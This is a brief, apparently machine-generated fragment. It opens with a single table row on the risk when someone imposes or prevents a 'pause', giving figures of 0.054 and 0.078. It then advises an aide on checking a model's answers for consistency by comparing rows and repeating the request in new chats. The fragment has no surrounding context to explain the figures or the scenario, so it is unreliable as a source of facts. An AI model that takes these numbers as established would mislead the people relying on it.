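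| The risk if someone imposes a pause regardless of circumstances, or prevents one | 0.054 or 0.078 |

If the last two rows of a model's answers are the same, its answer should include a reason why a pause wouldn't be evidence of anything else. If the risk is the same in every row, the model may not have used the condition. The aide can repeat the request in a few new chats to see whether the difference between imposing and preventing a pause is stable. She should keep the labels when she passes the numbers on.
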